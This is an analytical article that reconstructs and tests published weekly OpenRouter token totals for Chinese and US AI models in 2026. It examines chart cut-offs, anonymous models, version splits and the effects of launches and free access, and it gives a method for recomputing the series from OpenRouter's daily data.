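NBD left Hunter Alpha out of the Chinese total. Adding it to the three named Chinese models would give 4.80 trillion tokens, more than the published 4.69 trillion. NBD probably left it out of the US total too. The sums alone don't rule out that the US total includes it, but 宋 called it a mystery model and didn't assign it to a country.

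That was a reasonable choice when NBD published on 16 March. Speculation at the time linked the model, Hunter Alpha, to DeepSeek. On 18 March, Xiaomi's AI team announced that it was an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. The model's OpenRouter page, *Hunter Alpha* (2026), now also identifies it as an early testing version of MiMo-V2-Pro.

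Including Hunter Alpha raises the Chinese total for 9–15 March to 5.36 trillion tokens, which is 4 per cent above the February peak, while the published total is 9 per cent below it. The Chinese total also rises from 1.42 to 1.63 times the US total.

A script that sorted models by the first part of their identifiers, which normally names the developer, could make the opposite mistake. OpenRouter lists this model as "openrouter/hunter-alpha", and OpenRouter is a US company, so the script would add the model's tokens to the US total and reduce the Chinese multiple to 1.18. Chinese models lead under all three treatments, but by very different margins.

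Anonymous models had a larger effect in the autumn. Space Bunny Alpha, which outsiders had linked to MiniMax, ranked first in the week of 28 September–4 October and dropped off the chart the following week. 宋 reported that the Chinese total then rose by 50.96 per cent to 86.74 trillion tokens, which implies 57.5 trillion the week before.

That 57.5 trillion cannot have included Space Bunny Alpha, which ranked above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the earlier week. DeepSeek's model rose 60 per cent to 41 trillion tokens, so it had about 25.6 trillion in the earlier week. Adding two models of at least that size to the other Chinese models whose earlier traffic can be calculated would exceed the total. If Space Bunny Alpha was Chinese, the true total for the earlier week was at least 82 trillion, and the rise was about 5 per cent at most.

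### Versions of the same model

OpenRouter ranks free and paid versions of a model separately, so Tencent's Hy3 took two of the nine places in the week of 20–26 July. OpenRouter withdrew the free version that week, and its traffic fell by 85 per cent to 1.76 trillion tokens (宋, 2026, *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球*). The paid version's traffic rose by more than 999 per cent to 3.94 trillion.

Combined use of the free and paid versions of Hy3 fell by about half in a week, to 5.7 trillion tokens. The week before, the free version had about 11.7 trillion and the paid one less than 0.4 trillion. Neither version's change alone measures demand for Hy3. NBD's Chinese total includes both versions, so it reflects the combined fall.

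Combining versions of a model also frees a place in the list for another model, which probably explains the two conflicting US totals for 16–22 March, 3.536 and 2.954 trillion tokens. Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026) notes that the top nine for that week counted Xiaomi's test and official versions as one model. That top nine had five Chinese models and four US ones: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

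If the original chart listed Xiaomi's two versions, Hunter Alpha and MiMo-V2-Pro, separately, it had room for only three US models. Combining them would have made room for a fourth. The two US totals differ by 0.582 trillion tokens, which could be that fourth model's usage. The Chinese total is 7.359 trillion in both tallies, which is consistent with both tallies including the two Xiaomi versions.

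The merger also affects the 57 per cent growth reported for Chinese models that week. The starting total of 4.69 trillion tokens excludes Hunter Alpha. If the final total of 7.359 trillion includes it, the starting total should too, which raises that total to 5.36 trillion and reduces the growth to 37 per cent.

### The cut-off effect

In the week of 20–26 July, the US total fell by 67.86 per cent to 2.34 trillion tokens, and NBD's headline gave Chinese models a lead of 14.1 to 1. Most of that fall could have come from the chart's cut-off, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had ranked eighth and ninth the week before, dropped off the chart. That left Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) as the only US model on it.

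NBD's figures for this week allow a reconstruction of the entire chart. The seven Chinese models with published figures had 30.83 trillion tokens, and the Chinese total was 33 trillion, so the remaining 2.17 trillion belongs to one more Chinese model in seventh place:

| Place | Model | Tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.37 |
| 3 | Tencent Hy3 | 3.94 |
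| 4 | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | 3.17 |
| 5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.17 |
| 6 | Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | 2.34 |
| 7 | another Chinese model | *2.17* |
| 8 | StepFun Step 3.7 Flash | 1.92 |
| 9 | Tencent Hy3 (free) | 1.76 |

The national totals match the combined token counts of nine models, leaving no Chinese or US tokens for a tenth. OpenRouter may be counting the Others block as the tenth item when it describes the chart as a top ten.

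The ninth and last model on the chart had 1.76 trillion tokens, so each of the two Claude models that dropped off must have had less. The three US models together therefore had between 2.34 and 5.86 trillion, compared with 7.28 trillion the week before. Their combined traffic fell by at least 20 per cent, but the published fall of 68 per cent would be right only if use of both Claude models had stopped completely. On the same assumptions, the Chinese total was between 5.6 and 14.1 times the US total. Hy3 also took up two places on the chart, and combining them would have made room for the tenth-placed model, which may have been one of the Claudes.

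Replacing one model with another in the ranking can distort both countries' totals. In the week of 22–28 June, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped out from ninth place, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 entered in seventh with 2.11 trillion tokens, up 66 per cent. 宋 reported that the US total fell 26.22 per cent and the Chinese total rose 8.4 per cent.

GLM-5.2 therefore had about 1.27 trillion tokens the week before, too few to appear on the chart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the chart that week, so it must have had at least as many. Its removal from the chart accounts for more than four fifths of the 1.51 trillion drop in the US total, whether or not its use fell. If GLM-5.2 was the only new Chinese entry, adding its tokens to the earlier week's Chinese total reduces the Chinese rise to about 1.5 per cent.

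In February the cut-off was much lower, at around 0.44 trillion tokens. Even so, one US model near the bottom of the chart accounted for about a sixth of NBD's US total, so the weekly percentages were already sensitive to the cut-off.

### Assigning a model to a country

The models in the February totals were easy to assign to their developers' countries, but the rule is harder to apply to Composer 2, a coding model from the US company Cursor.

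In March, users noticed that Cursor's Composer 2 resembled Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. One described it as Kimi with reinforcement learning, further training in which a model learns from scores given to its outputs. Lv reported that Cursor then acknowledged building on Kimi and said it should have mentioned this from the start.

Under the usual rule, any traffic to Composer 2 would count as American. This is defensible because Cursor did the further training, released the product and sets its price. But Moonshot developed the model Cursor started from, so a comparison meant to show whose technology developers rely on would miss a Chinese contribution.

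Assigning models by their origin would be hard to do consistently. Companies don't always disclose what they built on, and Cursor did so only after users had found out. Someone would also have to decide how much further training turns a Chinese model into an American one. Assigning models by developer is cruder, but two people doing it will usually get the same answer, so it is better for checking a published total. The result doesn't measure all use of Chinese technology, so it is best described as use of models *from Chinese companies*.

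The Chinese total also includes work done for US companies, because the rule doesn't depend on who uses a model. Gülen quoted OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, as saying that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms".

Some comparisons count only some of a country's developers. According to the headline of 宋's June report, the US share had fallen from 72 to 33 per cent in a year. The figures come from the research organization Exponential View and cover only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude other US developers, such as Nvidia and xAI, so they are not comparable with NBD's national totals.

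### Repeating the calculation

Readers can test this reconstruction with OpenRouter's downloadable data by requesting the weeks beginning 9 and 16 February, grouped by calendar week, and selecting the nine largest named models in each. Free versions, which have the suffix ":free", should stay separate when reproducing NBD's totals.

For 16–22 February, the four largest Chinese entries should add up to about 5.16 trillion tokens. If the US entries add up to 2.7 trillion only without Trinity Large Preview, NBD left that model out. Repeating the test for the previous week would show whether the first reported Chinese lead was 1.4 to 1 or closer to 1.2 to 1.

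## Testing the overtaking against all traffic on OpenRouter

NBD's figures are not enough to establish whether Chinese models led on OpenRouter as a whole in February 2026. In the week of 16–22 February, NBD's totals for Chinese and US models left out about 44 per cent of the traffic. To lead overall, US models needed more than about 70 per cent of the omitted traffic that week, and more than about 62 per cent in the week of 9–15 February. Based on evidence from later months, the US share of such traffic could be anywhere from half to four fifths. US models may therefore have led in either week, and more likely than not did in the earlier one.

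### The 13.95 trillion tokens

NBD's report also gives 13.95 trillion tokens for mid-February and describes it as the usage of the top ten models. That description must be wrong. The two national totals for 16–22 February add up to only 7.86 trillion tokens and probably came from eight models. The other two would have needed about 3 trillion each to make up the difference, but MiniMax M2.5, the most-used model, had 2.45 trillion. Gülen put the top ten's total at 8.7 trillion.

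The 13.95 trillion figure fits well as a platform total, because it lies between the weekly total of about 12.1 trillion that Gülen reported on 25 February and the 16.9 trillion that figures from AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide imply for 9–15 March. NBD may have written "top ten" because the weekly chart has ten items (nine models and "Others"), which add up to the platform total.

The 13.95 trillion figure most likely belongs to 16–22 February. The platform total was rising every week at the time, so Gülen's 12.1 trillion would be from an earlier week. It fits 9–15 February, with a rise of 15 per cent to the following week. If 13.95 trillion were instead the figure for 9–15 February, the 12.1 trillion would have to date from 2–8 February or earlier, which is old for an article that otherwise covers 16–22 February.

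Misreading the chart's date labels can also shift a platform total by a week. Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday, gave 47.1 trillion tokens for the "week ended June 15", up from 44.6 trillion the week before. But 15 June was a Monday, and NBD's total for 1–7 June was 36.1 trillion, far below 44.6 trillion. 宋 reported 46.7 trillion for 22–28 June, about the same as the previous week. The figures agree if 47.1 trillion is the total for the week that *began* on 15 June. The labels therefore mark the start of each week, and a total labelled 16 February covers 16–22 February.

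### The bound for 16–22 February

Of the platform total of 13.95 trillion tokens, the charted Chinese models had 37 per cent and the charted US models had 19 per cent. The unassigned 44 per cent consists of "Others" and any charted model that NBD counted for neither country.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the unassigned traffic for that week, but we can work out how much of it US models needed in order to lead. Suppose for now that all of it was either Chinese or American:

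1. The unassigned traffic was 13.95 − 5.16 − 2.70 = 6.09 trillion tokens.
2. With only two countries, the leader is the one with more than half of the platform total, or 6.975 trillion.
3. US models already had 2.70 trillion, so they needed another 4.275 trillion.
4. That is 4.275 ÷ 6.09, or 70 per cent of the unassigned traffic.

For any week, if *C* is the Chinese total, *A* the US total and *U* the unassigned traffic, the share of *U* that US models need is:

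½ + (*C* − *A*) ÷ 2*U*

US models would need a slightly smaller share of the unassigned traffic if some of it went to models from other countries, such as those of the French company Mistral AI. US models would lead if their part exceeded the Chinese part by 2.46 trillion tokens, the gap between the national totals. If other countries' models had a tenth of the unassigned traffic, US models would need 65 per cent of it, leaving 25 per cent for Chinese models.

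The unassigned traffic almost certainly includes two American models, Trinity Large Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they had 0.88 trillion tokens on the leaderboard saved around 22 February, and NBD's US total seems to include neither. With those tokens added to the US total, US models would have needed 65 per cent of the remaining unassigned traffic to match the Chinese total.

The result also depends on the platform total. If that week's total was 12.1 trillion tokens rather than 13.95 trillion, there was less unassigned traffic, and US models would have needed 79 per cent of it to match Chinese models.

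### The bound for 9–15 February

The first reported Chinese lead, of 1.18 trillion tokens, is weaker. If the platform total was 12.1 trillion, the unassigned traffic was 5.04 trillion, and US models would have led overall with 62 per cent of that traffic. If the total for that week was instead 13.95 trillion, they would have needed only 59 per cent of the unassigned traffic.

If NBD left Trinity out of this week's total too, adding it to the US side reduces the share of the remaining unassigned traffic that US models would need. Using the total of 12.1 trillion tokens, that share falls to 58 per cent.

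### When the published totals remove the doubt

If the charted Chinese models account for more than half of all tokens on the platform, they lead US models regardless of which models the unassigned traffic belongs to. Their share had passed half by the week of 13–19 July. For the following week, 宋 reported that Chinese models accounted for 33 trillion of the platform's 58 trillion tokens.

The table applies the formula to selected weeks. The platform total for 9–15 February is Gülen's 12.1 trillion tokens, and the figures for 13–19 July come from the percentage changes that 宋 reported a week later.

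| Calendar week | Chinese share, per cent | US share, per cent | Unassigned, per cent | Part of unassigned traffic US models need to lead, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | 34.0 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 62 |
| 16–22 February | 37.0 | 19.4 | 43.7 | 70 |
| 9–15 March | 27.8 | 19.5 | 52.8 | 58 |
| 16–22 March | 36.1 | 14.5 | 49.4 | 72 |
| 23–29 March | 43.4 | 13.2 | 43.3 | 85 |
| 13–19 April | 21.6 | 23.8 | 54.6 | 48 |
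| 1–7 June | 39.3 | 8.9 | 51.8 | 79 |
| 22–28 June | 43.7 | 9.1 | 47.2 | 87 |
| 13–19 July | 58.1 | 11.7 | 30.2 | impossible |
| 20–26 July | 56.9 | 4.0 | 39.1 | impossible |
| 27 July–2 August | 49.5 | 7.7 | 42.8 | 99 |
| 7–13 September | 48.2 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 95 |
| 21–27 September | 42.6 | 9.7 | 47.7 | 85 |
| 5–11 October | 50.4 | 11.0 | 38.5 | impossible |
| 12–18 October | 48.3 | 10.6 | 41.1 | 96 |
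| 16–22 November | 52.9 | 9.1 | 37.9 | impossible |
| 30 November–6 December | 57.6 | 9.0 | 33.3 | impossible |

The Chinese share has dipped below half several times since July. In the week of 12–18 October, for example, Chinese models had 79.18 of 164 trillion tokens, according to 钛媒体's *中国大模型周调用量连续二十五周居全球首位*, a news brief from a Chinese technology site. US models would have led that week only if they had 96 per cent of the unassigned traffic, which is very unlikely.

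The figure for 21–27 September is low largely because it omits the anonymous model Space Bunny Alpha. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, a column on weekly token use, lists it as confirmed to be MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Counting it as Chinese raises the Chinese share for that week from 42.6 to 52.1 per cent.

### Counts by developer

OpenRouter's Market Share chart leaves less traffic unassigned than the chart of individual models because it adds up all of a developer's models before applying its cut-off. In the week to 1 November, for example, four DeepSeek models had a combined 69.63 trillion tokens. The two that ranked 11th and 18th accounted for 6.63 trillion of that. The chart of individual models would put this traffic under Others, while a chart of developers counts it under DeepSeek.

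CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) used 53 weeks of OpenRouter's data by developer, saved on 14 April. Each week names the nine largest developers and combines the rest. CodeSOTA compared the first four weeks of the series with the last four:

| Developers | First four weeks, per cent | Last four weeks, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | 15 | 52 |
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | 73 | 35 |

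Adding xAI and Nvidia brings the US share over the last four weeks to 37 per cent. Developers outside the top nine had about 11 per cent, and even if all of them were American, the US share would be only 48 per cent. Chinese developers therefore led over those four weeks as a whole.

CodeSOTA's amounts are clearly tokens, despite the chart's "text request" label. They imply a total of about 76 trillion for the last four weeks, or 19 trillion a week, which is close to OpenRouter's token totals at the time.

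CodeSOTA probably understates the Chinese share because it counts a developer as zero in any week when that developer is outside the top nine. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.5 was among February's most-used models, therefore adds nothing to the Chinese total for the last four weeks. CodeSOTA also lists TNG Tech, a German company that has published models based on DeepSeek's, as Chinese, but this doesn't inflate the total for those weeks because TNG Tech counts as zero too.

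CodeSOTA's figures show the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI falling from 72 per cent in June 2025 to 33 per cent in June 2026, a decline similar to the one in Exponential View's figures. Most of the decline had therefore happened by mid-April 2026.

OpenRouter's own comparison by country puts the overtaking later. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on 28 July, citing OpenRouter, that the overall share of Chinese models had passed that of US models in early June. In the 28 days to 26 July, Chinese models had about 63.5 per cent of traffic and US models 35.5 per cent, so the comparison assigns nearly all traffic to one of the two countries.

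The counts give these dates for the crossing:

| Count | What it names | When Chinese models passed US models |
|---|---|---|
| NBD's national totals | nine models | 9–15 February, then again on 2 March and 27 April |
| CodeSOTA | nine developers | by mid-April |
| Exponential View | three US companies | no date, as it gives no Chinese share |
| OpenRouter's country shares | almost all traffic | early June |

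CodeSOTA's result conflicts with OpenRouter's June date if that was the first time Chinese models took the overall lead, but they may have been regaining it. The charted US models were ahead from 13 to 26 April, when US models needed less than half of the unassigned traffic to lead overall, and they may have stayed ahead on the whole platform for some weeks longer. If OpenRouter also used a 28-day share for June, its date would be later than the weekly change. Either way, Chinese models led NBD's totals for about five weeks before the date OpenRouter gives for the overall lead.

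### Who had the unassigned traffic

OpenAI accounts for a large part of the unassigned traffic in February. None of its models was in the top ten on the leaderboard saved around 22 February, so all its traffic was probably unassigned. In CodeSOTA's series, OpenAI had 11.4 per cent of the platform's tokens in the first four weeks and 9.8 per cent in the last four. At 10 per cent, it would have had about 1.4 trillion tokens in the week of 16–22 February.

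Adding Trinity and Gemini 2.5 Flash gives US models about 2.3 trillion of the 4.275 trillion extra tokens they needed to lead. To get the rest, they would have needed just over half of the remaining 3.8 trillion tokens of traffic. For 9–15 February, the same calculation adds only OpenAI and Trinity, and US models would have needed about 43 per cent of the remaining traffic.

The unassigned traffic seems to have been mostly American in July too, judging by OpenRouter's shares for that month. In the last two of the four weeks, the charted Chinese models had 57.5 per cent of all tokens and the charted US models had 8 per cent, leaving 34.5 per cent unassigned. Assuming OpenRouter's shares are shares of tokens, US models had about 80 per cent of the unassigned traffic if those two weeks were typical of all four, or about two thirds if the first two weeks were more like 22–28 June.

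Extending the count from the charted models to the top 20 adds almost equal numbers of Chinese and US tokens. For the week to 1 November, the DoNews column counted 116.5 trillion tokens for the 11 Chinese models in the top 20 and 38.54 trillion for the nine US ones. The charted totals for that week were about 99.5 trillion and 20.7 trillion, based on the changes DoNews reported for the following week. The longer list added 17 trillion Chinese tokens and 17.9 trillion US tokens. Models below the top 20 accounted for another 39 trillion tokens, but their countries are unknown.

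None of these estimates comes from February, and the market was changing quickly. They don't settle which country's models led overall in the week of 16–22 February, because the 70 per cent that US models needed is within the range estimated for later months. In the week of 9–15 February, US models more likely than not still led, because they needed a lower percentage and all of OpenAI's traffic was probably missing from the US total.

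### Recomputing the series from the daily data

OpenRouter's downloadable data can replace most of these estimates with counts, because they name far more models than the weekly chart. OpenRouter documents the dataset under the name rankings-daily. The procedure is:

1. Request the dates. With any OpenRouter access key, query rankings-daily with a `start_date` of 2026-02-09 and an `end_date` of 2026-02-22. OpenRouter includes both dates and uses UTC days. Without a start date, the query begins 30 days before the end date. A key allows 30 requests a minute, and an account allows 500 a day.
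2. Save the response with its `as_of` time, which records when OpenRouter generated it. OpenRouter keeps adding incoming usage data, so a later download may differ slightly.
3. Convert `total_tokens` to numbers, because OpenRouter supplies them as text. Then add up each model's tokens from Monday to Sunday, keeping free and paid versions separate.
4. Add up the "other" rows, which cover models outside each day's top 50, for the same days. The named models and "other" together make the platform total. If the dating above is right, it should be about 12.1 trillion tokens for 9–15 February and 13.95 trillion for 16–22 February.
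5. Assign a country to each model using the developer's name at the start of its identifier.
6. Calculate the national totals twice, once from the nine largest models to reproduce NBD's method and once from all the named models.

A country table for step 5 can start with these developers:

| Country | Developer names in the identifiers |
|---|---|
| China | deepseek, minimax, moonshotai, qwen, stepfun, tencent, xiaomi, z-ai |
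| United States | anthropic, arcee-ai, google, meta-llama, microsoft, nousresearch, nvidia, openai, x-ai |
| Other countries | mistralai (France), tngtech (Germany) |
| Check by hand | openrouter |

The last row is for anonymous models. Besides Hunter Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha, a series for all of 2026 includes Owl Alpha, which DoNews identifies as Meituan's LongCat-2.0, and Ox Alpha, which it identifies as Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. Counting them as Chinese from their launch gives the best estimate of Chinese usage. A series meant to show what a newspaper could have known at the time has to leave them unassigned until their developers came forward.

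The top 50 can change daily. A model near the bottom may have its own row on Monday and be part of "other" on Tuesday, so its weekly sum is a minimum. This should not affect the nine largest models unless one launched or disappeared during the week. It doesn't change the platform total, because "other" includes the missing traffic.

The result should give the Chinese, US and unassigned shares of the platform total, and list other countries separately if their shares are large enough to matter. For the week to 1 November, the top 20 models give 60 per cent Chinese and 20 per cent US, leaving 20 per cent unassigned. DoNews reported 75.14 per cent Chinese and 24.86 per cent US, which are shares of the top 20 alone.

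A lead is certain if the gap between the two countries is larger than the unassigned traffic. In that November week the gap was 78 trillion tokens and the unassigned traffic was 39 trillion, so Chinese models led. If February's gap is smaller than the "other" row, the formula above gives the share of that row at which the lead would switch countries. In that case, the checker should publish that share beside the national totals.

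## Finding which models and applications moved the totals

The Chinese lead in both weeks NBD reported depended on one new model, MiniMax M2.5. Without its tokens, the Chinese total would have been below the US total in the week of 9–15 February and level with it in the week of 16–22 February. The Chinese total then fell because use of M2.5 dropped and GLM-5 left the chart. It recovered in early March, mainly because of the free version of Step 3.5 Flash. New releases and free access fit the timing of these changes better than low prices do.

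### The Chinese total by model

In trillions of tokens, with estimates in italics, the Chinese total breaks down like this:

| Calendar week | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Step 3.5 Flash (free) | Other charted Chinese models | Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | 1.44 | *0.74* | – | *1.94* | 4.12 |
| 16–22 February | 2.45 | *0.72* | – | *1.99* | 5.16 |
| 23 February–1 March | *1.54* | *0.80* | – | *0.77* | *3.11* |
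| 2–8 March | *1.86* | *0.83* | *0.75* | *0.75* | 4.19 |
| 9–15 March | 1.75 | 1.04 | 1.34 | *0.56* | 4.69 |

In the first two weeks, the other models were Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. DeepSeek's figures for the first and third weeks cover seven-day periods that differ from the calendar weeks by a day or two.

MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February, according to both *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) and OpenRouter. The model was therefore available for at most four days of the week of 9–15 February. In that time it processed 1.44 trillion tokens, equal to 45 per cent of that week's 3.21 trillion rise in the platform's total and 78 per cent of the rise in the Chinese total.

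The following week, 16–22 February, M2.5's total rose by 1.01 trillion tokens to 2.45 trillion because the model was available for seven days instead of four. Its daily average hardly changed, going from about 0.36 trillion tokens in the first four days to 0.35 trillion. The rise in M2.5's total almost equals the 1.04 trillion increase in the Chinese total, so the 25 per cent growth in NBD's second week is largely an effect of the release date.

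### Removing one model at a time

Subtracting each new Chinese model from the totals gives these results, in trillions of tokens:

| Model removed | Release date | Chinese total without it, 9–15 February | Chinese total without it, 16–22 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12 February | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | *2.7* | 3.95 |
| GLM-5 | 12 February | *3.7* | 4.38 |
| US total for comparison | – | 2.94 | 2.70 |

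The estimates for the first week come from the leaderboard saved around 22 February, which gives each model's change from the previous seven days. GLM-5 had 0.95 trillion tokens after a rise of 158 per cent, so it had about 0.37 trillion the week before.

The saved copy has no plus or minus signs, but Kimi K2.5's 20 per cent change must be a fall, from about 1.38 trillion to 1.1 trillion tokens. That would give Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 a combined total of about 2.5 trillion tokens in the earlier seven days, close to the 2.68 trillion for Chinese models other than M2.5 in the calendar week. If its usage had risen instead, the three would have totalled only about 2 trillion.

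In the first week, Kimi K2.5 mattered as much to the Chinese lead as M2.5 did. It had been growing before M2.5 existed. Aigazine reported that in an earlier week Kimi K2.5 led OpenRouter with 856 billion tokens, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 796 billion.

The subtraction shows how much the published lead depended on a single model. It can't show what would have happened if MiniMax had not released M2.5, because the model's users would have sent at least some of their requests to other models. If all 1.44 trillion tokens had gone to other charted models, Chinese models would have needed more than 59 per cent of them, or 0.85 trillion, to keep the lead.

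Some of M2.5's users probably came from other Chinese models. Kimi K2.5 lost about a fifth of its traffic as M2.5 grew, and the older MiniMax M2.1 was an obvious model to switch from. NBD's Chinese total for 16–22 February did not include M2.1, so any tokens that moved from M2.1 to M2.5 raised that total without raising the use of Chinese models.

### How users respond to new models

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found the same pattern of fast adoption in earlier OpenRouter data. The study collected daily usage for 249 models from January to April 2025 and compared other models' traffic before and after three major releases. Use of each new model jumped immediately and settled within a few weeks.

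The releases differed in where their traffic came from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without a matching fall in traffic to any of the models Fradkin compared it with, which suggests it brought new traffic to OpenRouter. These are before-and-after comparisons, so another event in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have affected the results.

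MiniMax's next release followed the Claude pattern. On a leaderboard that OpenRouter published around 1 April, M2.5 had fallen by 34 per cent to 768 billion tokens, while the new M2.7 had risen by 82 per cent to 1.32 trillion. Their combined total had grown by about 11 per cent, so a report on M2.5 alone would have wrongly suggested that MiniMax's traffic was falling.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the top model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months. The ten leading models in December 2025 had just 20 per cent of the traffic four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

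Part of this turnover comes from users trying a model and leaving. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, where about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one model, which the economists interpret as a sign of experimentation.

Aubakirova and Midha followed groups of users who began using a model in the same month. Most groups shrank quickly. The most loyal ones, such as those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, still had about 40 per cent of their users in the fifth month. Some DeepSeek users left and came back a few months later.

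It looks like many users tried M2.5 and fewer kept using it. Its weekly usage peaked at 2.45 trillion tokens, then stayed between 1.5 and 1.9 trillion for three weeks. A drop in the second or third week after a release is therefore normal, and comparing countries during a launch week will favour the country with the newest model.

### Low prices

Raschka says M2.5 is popular partly because it is smaller and cheaper than its rivals but roughly as capable. It has 230 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5 and 1 trillion for Kimi K2.5.

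A low price can help explain why developers chose M2.5 over a similar model, but not why the Chinese total overtook the US total in February rather than months earlier. Demirer and colleagues found that in 2025 open-source models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, already cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar measured ability. The open-source share of tokens still stayed below 30 per cent.

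Two studies estimated how strongly use responds to price, and their results look very different:

- Demirer and colleagues compared companies that offer the same model at different prices and used day-to-day changes in those prices. They found an elasticity just above one, meaning that a company that cuts its price by 1 per cent gains slightly more than 1 per cent in tokens.
- Aubakirova and Midha compared different models and found almost no relationship. A price 10 per cent lower went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use.

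The studies measured different choices. A developer loses little by moving to a cheaper supplier of the same model, so small price differences matter, but moving to a cheaper model can mean worse answers. Expensive models are also often better, which hides some of the effect of price in studies that compare models.

Demirer and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to short-term price changes, although it includes tokens that moved between suppliers of the same model, which didn't change that model's total. Neither estimate covers free models, on which developers can run large experiments that they would not have paid for.

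### OpenClaw and the tokens an agent uses

OpenClaw was the largest public app on OpenRouter in February. Johnston and Incera (2026) describe it as an open-source agent program that runs on the user's computer. The user gives it a task and chooses the model it calls at each step.

An agent's prompts usually repeat the earlier text, so their total length grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000. The prompts for 20 steps then total 390,000 tokens, although the task involves only about 30,000 tokens of distinct text. The prompts for 40 steps total 1.18 million tokens, about three times as many. Developers can reduce the total by shortening the earlier text that each prompt repeats.

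OpenRouter's list from around 22 February shows 291 billion tokens for OpenClaw, probably for one day. By its list from around 25 February, a Wednesday, the coding agent Kilo Code had risen from 142 to 180 billion and the video editor Descript from 25.1 to 39.1 billion, while the game Pax Historia had fallen from 9.67 to 5.88 billion. These changes are what one would expect between a weekend day and a working day, when people use work software more and play games less.

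If OpenClaw's 291 billion tokens is a daily figure, it used about 2 trillion a week, or 15 per cent of the platform total. If the figure is weekly, its share was 2 per cent. By about 1 April, OpenClaw's figure had reached 894 billion. If both figures are daily, OpenClaw accounted for about three tenths of OpenRouter's growth since mid-February.

OpenClaw therefore probably explains much of the growth in total traffic. Whether it helped Chinese models overtake US ones depends on which models its users chose, and the list of apps does not break down each app's tokens by model. The February forum post *openrouter rankings for programming tokens show sharp rise in open models* cited free access to Kimi K2.5 in OpenClaw as a big reason for that model's lead. The post has no figures for OpenClaw's use of Kimi K2.5, so it is evidence only of what one user believed at the time.

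### Free access to M2.5

M2.5 also had a free offer at launch, when Kilo, the company behind Kilo Code, made it free to all its users for the first week. At the start of 2026, Darko from Kilo had announced a similar offer for M2.1 in *MiniMax M2.1 is Free in Kilo for a Limited Time*, as MiniMax was withdrawing the free version of M2.

If Kilo's offer began on the release date, it ended around 19 February, shortly before M2.5's traffic fell. Kilo Code was OpenRouter's second-largest public app, so the end of the offer could have visibly reduced that traffic.

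However, the M2.5 figures may not include the free model. Kilo's *MiniMax* page lists it as a separate version, "minimax/minimax-m2.5:free". No free version of M2.5 appeared in the top ten on the leaderboard saved around 22 February, so it must have had fewer than 437 billion tokens in those seven days. Either Kilo's users sent relatively few free requests through OpenRouter, or Kilo routed those requests to the paid version and someone else covered the cost.

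Free access explains little of M2.5's rise in the first case, but could explain a large part of both the rise and the fall in the second. A sharp drop in OpenRouter's daily data for the paid version around 19 February would support the second case.

### The fall in late February

The Chinese total fell by 2.05 trillion tokens in the week of 23 February–1 March. M2.5's drop of 37 per cent accounts for 0.91 trillion of that, and GLM-5's removal from the chart accounts for 0.78 trillion. Most of the rest came from Kimi K2.5.

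GLM-5's part of the fall came mostly from how tokens were counted, because the model still had more than 600 billion tokens around that time, according to CGTN.

M2.5's decline was real and had begun before NBD's second week ended. The leaderboard from around 25 February listed the model at 2.09 trillion tokens for the week, a change of 15 per cent. This must have been a fall, from 2.46 trillion, because the two weeks then add up to 4.55 trillion, exactly the figure KrASIA gave for M2.5's use in February up to that point. The earlier week included at most six days of M2.5 use, so average daily use had fallen by at least 27 per cent.

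Another explanation, from the Chinese technology news outlet QbitAI, is that a change in the price of Gemini 3 Flash and an update to OpenClaw caused the fall. The price change can account for only a small part of it. Between about 22 and 28 February, Gemini 3 Flash Preview rose from 838 to 997 billion tokens, a gain of 0.16 trillion, while M2.5 fell from 2.83 to about 1.7 trillion, a loss of about 1.13 trillion. Even if every token Gemini gained had come from M2.5, that would explain about 14 per cent of the loss.

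The OpenClaw part of the explanation is harder to rule out. If OpenClaw had about 2 trillion tokens a week, an update that moved many of its users to another model could have caused a fall the size of M2.5's. OpenClaw's traffic rose from 291 billion to 316 billion tokens between the two February lists, so its users were not leaving OpenRouter, but they may have been changing models. OpenRouter's page for each model lists the apps that use it most, so copies of the M2.5 page from before and after the update would show whether OpenClaw's users moved away from M2.5.

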